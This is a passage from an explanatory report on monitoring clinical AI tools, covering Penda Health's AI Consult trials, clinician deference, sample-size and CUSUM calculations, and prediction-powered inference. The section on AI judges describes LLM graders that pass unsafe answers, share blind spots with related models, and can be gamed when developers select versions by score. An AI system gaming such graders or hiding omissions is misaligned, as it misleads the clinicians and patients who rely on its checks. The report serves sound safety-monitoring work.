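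A high override rate could mean that clinicians did not see the warnings, did not read them or chose not to act on them. Penda first checked the red warnings and found them generally good. Its staff then watched clinicians in every clinic and found that the AI often responded too slowly to be useful, and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A log without timestamps would have recorded such late warnings as overrides.

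Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the warnings to leave out tests the clinics couldn't do. It coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, chose respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their "left in red" rate compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the shadow group.

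Care seems to have improved too. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool, which could easily have been chance. In the following seven weeks, they were 13% less common, with a plausible range of 7% to 18%, and diagnostic errors were 16% less common. Penda made many changes at once, so it is hard to know which mattered. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra coaching, which only the clinicians with the tool received.

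#### What the left in red rate misses

The "left in red" rate measures how often clinicians leave red warnings unresolved, which was Penda's problem at the time. It is a poor measure of deference because a clinician who obeys every red warning, right or wrong, would score a perfect 0%. By the end of the study, the best-scoring tenth of clinicians had reached 0%, which could mean that they were excellent clinicians or that they deferred completely.

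Ranking people on this rate could encourage them to defer to the AI. One clinician complained that the AI showed red for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Leaving that warning in red would be the right decision, but it would lower the clinician's rank.

The rate also leaves out errors that the AI never flagged. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red, 54% where it was left in yellow and 34% where it was left in green. The colours were informative, but about a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error. The physicians agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool's feedback can mean "you're on the right track", and a clinician who takes a green tick that way has less reason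 to recheck the treatment.

Two deaths during the study show the risk of shadow mode and the importance of a complete log. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after a visit in which the AI produced several red warnings. The clinician was in the shadow group and couldn't see them. An infant with fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. The AI had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements and the pop-ups did not always appear.

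Korom and colleagues also checked whether the clinicians' skill changed. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% in the shadow group. The researchers interpret this as learning, which would be the opposite of what may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy specialists. The result is encouraging, but the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the AI accepts. A better test would be to give clinicians practice cases without the tool and have people mark their work.

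#### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed.

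Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. A co-author estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

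The trial may have understated what the tool can do. It added no incentives to use the tool, and the earlier study found little effect until Penda began coaching and ranking people. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used an earlier version of the tool and may have learned from it.

The most useful part for measuring deference is a review in which Kenyan family physicians rated 1,000 red warnings. They judged 918 to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, so they followed 77% at least partly. That figure is almost no help in measuring how often they accept wrong advice, because the 42 bad warnings could account for at most 4 of the 77 percentage points.

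The totals show that clinicians completely rejected at least 150 sound warnings, more than three times the number of bad warnings. For red warnings at Penda, ignoring good advice was therefore probably a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. This may not hold for green ticks, which this review did not cover.

### AI judges

Penda's tool produced more than 8,000 responses a day during the 2025 study, far more than physicians could read. One solution is an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria.

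Korom and colleagues similarly asked two LLMs, GPT-4.1 and o3, to rate the visits as the physicians had. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly better than the physicians' ratings agreed with one another, which is a reasonable argument for using the models. But the models' ratings also showed a larger reduction in treatment errors from AI Consult, 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings.

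The models may have been right. However, Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians, writing with an LLM's feedback, had changed their notes in ways that suit an LLM. All three models also come from OpenAI, which funded the study. If AI Consult misses the absence of a pregnancy test, a related model may miss it too, and both will pass the visit.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that judges have such blind spots. In one study of eight judge designs, the judges detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. This is a serious weakness for finding false all-clears, where the error is often an omission. In a study of decision support for children's care, when judges were asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers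 that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so adding more judges may only make a shared mistake look more certain.

A high agreement rate can hide this problem too. If clinicians rate five of 100 notes unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with them on 95% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones.

Some programmes send clinicians only the cases that the judge flags as uncertain. This saves time, but clinicians don't see the errors that the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases that the judge has passed. The clinicians should not see the judge's verdict first, because they may defer to it as other users defer to the original software.

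The cases should also be new. Rescoring a fixed set of old notes can show that the judge has changed, but not whether it works on current patients. A fixed set also becomes less useful once developers adjust the software to do well on it. For example, suppose an AI system that writes visit notes leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge's criteria don't cover such instructions. If developers keep choosing the version with the highest score, the omission may become more common while the scores improve.

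Nobody has yet tested these recommendations as a whole, and some of the evidence comes from studies that have not been peer reviewed. Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. When three urologists reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about the same consultations, they often disagreed on which warnings mattered. At least some of the random cases therefore need two independent reviewers, so that the programme can tell a judge's mistake from an ordinary difference of opinion.

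## How many cases are needed to detect harm

A hospital that verifies a random sample of its cases every month, without error, may still need years to notice that its software is causing more missed diagnoses. Misses are rare, so even doubling their rate adds only a few to the sample, and a few extra misses could easily be due to chance.

### When checks find no misses

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n verified cases contain no misses is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n verified cases contain no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three.

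For example, if an expert re-examines 300 patients whom the software cleared and finds them all healthy, the software could still be missing disease in up to 1% of the patients it clears. If it clears 20,000 patients a year, that would be up to 200 patients whose disease was missed.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug side effects. If only 30 of the 300 patients were over 80, the miss rate in that age group could be as high as about 10%.

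*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, advises asking how thorough the search was before trusting a count of zero. If the expert's check detects only half of the missed disease, the upper limit in the example doubles to 2%.

### Detecting a rise

To detect a rise in the miss rate from p0 to p1, a hospital needs roughly

n = [(1.645·√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842·√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

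verified cases. The number 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

| Rise in the miss rate | Verified cases needed | At 50 a month | At 400 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 790 | 16 months | 2 months |
| 1% to 1.5% | 2,800 | 4.7 years | 7 months |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 13 years | 20 months |

In 790 cases, the hospital would expect about eight misses if its miss rate had not changed and 16 if it had doubled. Counts this small often vary by three or four by chance alone, so fewer cases would not be enough.

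These figures are somewhat low. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for the first row gives about 900 cases. The formula also applies only if the hospital already knows its old miss rate. A hospital that has to measure the old rate needs about 1,800 verified cases from before the change and another 1,800 from after it. Few hospitals will have the earlier 1,800 unless they started verifying cases before they suspected a problem.

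The time needed to verify each case further delays the detection of harm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm on a simulated mental-health model that got worse over 20 steps. When the true answers arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, it went off several steps later, and when they arrived a month late, it never went off. The alarm's failure at a month was partly due to the short test, since a month took up 18 of the 20 steps. But with many diseases, a missed diagnosis takes much longer than a month to become apparent.

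### Cumulative sum charts

The formula assumes that the hospital knows when to start counting. If it counts from January and the software gets worse in October, nine good months dilute the bad ones. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by keeping a running score that effectively restarts whenever results are good.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe the method for surgeons who want to monitor their complications. Applied to missed diagnoses, it works as follows:

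- Choose the acceptable miss rate, p0, and the rate the chart should detect, p1.
- Start the score at zero.
- After each miss, add ln(p1/p0).
- After each correct case, add ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is a small negative number.
- If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
- If it passes a set limit, raise an alarm and investigate.

With rates of 1% and 2%, each miss adds 0.693 and each correct case subtracts about 0.010, so it takes about 68 correct cases to cancel one miss. In this example the limit is 1.7:

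| Verified cases | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct | Would fall below zero | 0 |
| 1 miss | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 correct | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| 1 miss | +0.69 | 1.18 |
| 15 correct | −0.15 | 1.03 |
| 1 miss | +0.69 | 1.72 (alarm) |

Resetting the score to zero stops a good record from hiding a recent decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared CUSUM charts with charts that add up expected minus observed deaths and never reset. In their simulation, surgeons with a normal death rate of 10% had six deaths in a row shortly before their hundredth patient. At patient 100, all of the CUSUM charts were above their limit, but only 32% of the others were, because earlier good results had offset the recent deaths.

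The choice of limit is a trade between false alarms and delay. For a hospital with 50 verified cases a month, the averages are approximately:

| Limit | Time between false alarms at a 1% miss rate | Time to an alarm after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 months (400 cases) | 3 months (140 cases) |
| 1.7 | 26 months (1,300 cases) | 6 months (280 cases) |
| 3.0 | 12 years (7,000 cases) | 12 months (590 cases) |

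A limit of 1.0 would probably cause so many false alarms that staff would lose patience within a year or two. A limit of 3.0 would give almost no false alarms, but patients would be exposed to the worse software for about a year. The right choice depends on how serious a miss is and how much work each investigation takes.

Individual delays vary a lot around these averages. Steiner and Woodall simulated charts with a limit of 1.7 for a death rate of 2% where 1% was expected. After 200 patients, only 32% of the charts were above the limit.

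The chart can also adjust for how ill each patient is by using a separate expected risk for each one. Without this adjustment, a month of unusually difficult cases can look like a software failure. Even with it, an alarm shows only that misses have become more common. The hospital still has to find out whether the software, its users or something else is responsible.

### Methods that need fewer verified answers

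Verifying answers takes a lot of expert time, while a computer can produce rough answers for every patient. Prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of answers. A program estimates the miss rate across all cases, experts verify a random sample, and the hospital uses that sample to correct the program's estimate.

In an invented example, a program reads the later medical records of 10,000 patients whom the software cleared and estimates that 3.0% were ill. Experts then check 500 of these patients, chosen at random. The program counts 20 of the 500 as ill (4.0%), but the experts find 17 (3.4%), so the program's estimate for this sample is 0.6 percentage points too high. Subtracting 0.6 points from 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 2.4% for all 10,000.

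The experts' sample alone would have given an estimate of 3.4%, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 5.0%. If the program and the experts disagreed about only five of the 500 patients, the range for the corrected estimate is about 1.5% to 3.3%. Without the program, the experts would have had to verify more than 1,000 patients to get an equally precise estimate.

The method does not require the program to be accurate, because the experts measure its errors. A poor program just saves little or no work. But the experts must choose patients at random, and their own answers must be right.

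Experts can save more work by concentrating on doubtful cases. The hospital gives each case its own chance of selection and weights the results to compensate, so a patient with a 10% chance counts ten times. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extended this to hospitals that have several programs of differing cost and accuracy. For each patient, the method chooses which programs to run and sets the chance that an expert checks the answer. When the budget was tight enough for these choices to matter, the plausible ranges were 10% to 40% narrower than with a single program, roughly the same improvement as having 1.2 to 2.8 times as many verified cases.

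The mathematical guarantee holds only if every case has at least some minimum chance of selection. This matters for false all-clears, because every program may rate them as certain. Experts will rarely select such a case, and when they do, it may count as a hundred cases, so a single miss can greatly change the estimate. A hospital mainly worried about false all-clears should probably choose part of its sample purely at random.

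*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to continuous monitoring. The method raises an alarm when the error rate has very probably risen by more than a tolerated amount, and it limits the chance of a false alarm however often the hospital checks. That limit doesn't guarantee that the method will detect harm quickly, since an alarm that never went off would also meet it.

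Some programmes use substitutes for expert answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the imaging software's predictions. Local staff then inspect the disagreements. According to the review, the extracted diagnoses may be wrong. If a radiologist saw the software's false all-clear before writing the report, and deferred to it by writing "no fracture", the comparison will count the error as agreement.

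The easiest tests to run need no diagnoses, because they compare the patients or images that the software receives now with those it received before. In the earlier example of the family practice, such a test might have detected the new camera within weeks. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for a change like this first and then testing whether the software has become less accurate, which would let a hospital save its verified answers for the second test. But a change in the images may be harmless, and the first test can't detect harm that occurs without such a change, as when emergency doctors stop checking the software's answers.

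### When treatment changes the outcome

Verified answers can still mislead. If treatment prevents the problem a warning predicted, the correct warning looks false, as in the earlier example of low blood pressure. All-clears can look more accurate than they are, because doctors may treat some cleared patients who seem ill, leaving healthier patients in the untreated group.

A simple remedy is to count only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment can't have changed. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that this can work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds:

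- Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other recorded factors that the chart includes, the treated and untreated would have done equally well without treatment.
- The untreated patients differ from the rest, but the difference stays the same over time.

Neither condition is easy to check. The second fails if doctors notice that the software has got worse and start to rely more on their own judgement. In a simulation where this happened at the same time as the decline, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues think this timing is unlikely.

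In another simulation, doctors trusted the software too much and treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. If the software became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. Too much trust can therefore delay the discovery of the software's errors even in a hospital that monitors it carefully. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference to when the alarm came.

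#### Random sampling

If the disease is already present or absent when the software assesses the patient, the hospital can verify the diagnosis in a random sample of patients, regardless of what the software predicted or the doctor decided. This avoids the bias from following up only positive results. It doesn't help with predictions such as "likely to develop sepsis", because treatment may prevent the outcome, so nobody can verify the prediction.

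Whether an extra test is ethical depends on how much it burdens the patient. A sputum sample is easy to justify, but a biopsy in someone who seems healthy usually is not.

#### Staggered introduction

A hospital group can introduce software at a few clinics at a time, in random order, and compare clinics with and without it in the same months. Suppose that missed fractures rise from 10 to 15 per 1,000 patients at clinics using the software and from 10 to 14 at those still waiting for it. In a before-and-after comparison, the software would appear to cause five extra misses per 1,000, but four of them probably have another cause, such as an icy winter.

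A staggered rollout, in which clinics start using the software at different times, is often the easiest design to defend, because few organisations can train all their staff at once and every clinic eventually gets the software. But if the software clearly helps, patients at the last clinics wait longer than necessary. The comparison also ends when the last clinic starts, so it can't detect a fault that appears two years later. It measures the combined effect of the software and its users, which is what matters to patients, but it doesn't show which of the two needs correcting.

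#### Random withholding

A hospital can keep a permanent comparison group by hiding the software's output for a random share of patients, as in shadow mode. Feng and colleagues mention this as an option where it is ethical.

Hiding the output from fewer patients makes the comparison slower. Suppose that doctors miss 1% of diagnoses without the software and 2% with it, and that the hospital verifies 400 cases a month:

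| Share of patients whose output is hidden | Verified cases needed | Of these, with the output hidden | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 1,800 | 9 months |
| 5% | 13,500 | 680 | 34 months |

Withholding the software from a smaller share of patients is more cautious only if the software helps them. If it harms them, far more people are exposed before anyone finds out. Withholding is easiest to defend when doctors don't know whether the software helps or harms, and a hospital should stop the comparison once the answer is reasonably clear.

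Randomising treatment itself would remove more of the bias, but it doesn't always speed up detection. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated software that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could give patients an early follow-up appointment or discharge them without one. Partly randomising this choice sped up detection when the software's predictions became less accurate for patients with an appointment. It slowed detection when the predictions became less accurate for patients without one, because randomisation left fewer such patients to learn from.

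Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest method in some simulations and among the slowest in others. A hospital can't know in advance which situation it is in, so it can't rely on this method to be fast.

### Pooling hospitals

Ten hospitals that each verify 50 cases a month verify a total of 500. If the same fault affects all ten, together they can detect it about ten times as fast as one hospital could alone. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 16 months instead of 13 years.

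If the fault affects only one hospital, pooling does the opposite. When that hospital's miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the pooled rate rises only to 1.1%:

| Where the miss rate doubles | Cases used | Rise in those cases | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hospitals | One hospital's | 1% to 2% | 790 | 16 months |
| All ten hospitals | All | 1% to 2% | 790 | Under 2 months |
| One hospital | That hospital's | 1% to 2% | 790 | 16 months |
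| One hospital | All | 1% to 1.1% | 63,000 | Over 10 years |

Each hospital can have its own chart alongside the pooled one, but more charts mean more false alarms. With a limit of 1.7, each hospital's chart gives a false alarm about every 26 months, so ten charts together give one every two or three months. Raising the limit to 3.0 reduces the combined rate to about one every 14 months, but detecting a doubling at one hospital then takes a year on average. Hospitals also differ in size, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, which applies CUSUM charts to German hospital data, stresses that a fair comparison must account for how many patients each hospital treats.

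Pooling can hide harm in one group of users in the same way. Suppose radiologists decide 450 of the 500 verified cases each month, and emergency doctors working at night decide the other 50. If the emergency doctors begin to defer to the software and their miss rate rises from 1% to 3%, the overall rate rises only to 1.2%. Detecting that overall increase would take almost three years, whereas a separate chart for the emergency doctors would probably reveal the increase in their miss rate in about half a year. If the radiologists improved slightly over the same period, the overall rate might not rise at all.

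A separate chart is possible only if the records include the user's role, and someone has to choose beforehand which groups to follow. In the 2023 simulations by Feng and colleagues, the advantage of monitoring subgroups depended on how widespread the decline was and whether it fell within a group they had specified in advance. Dolin and colleagues suggest also searching the data for the group whose results have worsened most, with a minimum group size. A search through enough groups will find one that seems to be doing badly, so the hospital should confirm the result with new cases before acting on it, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.
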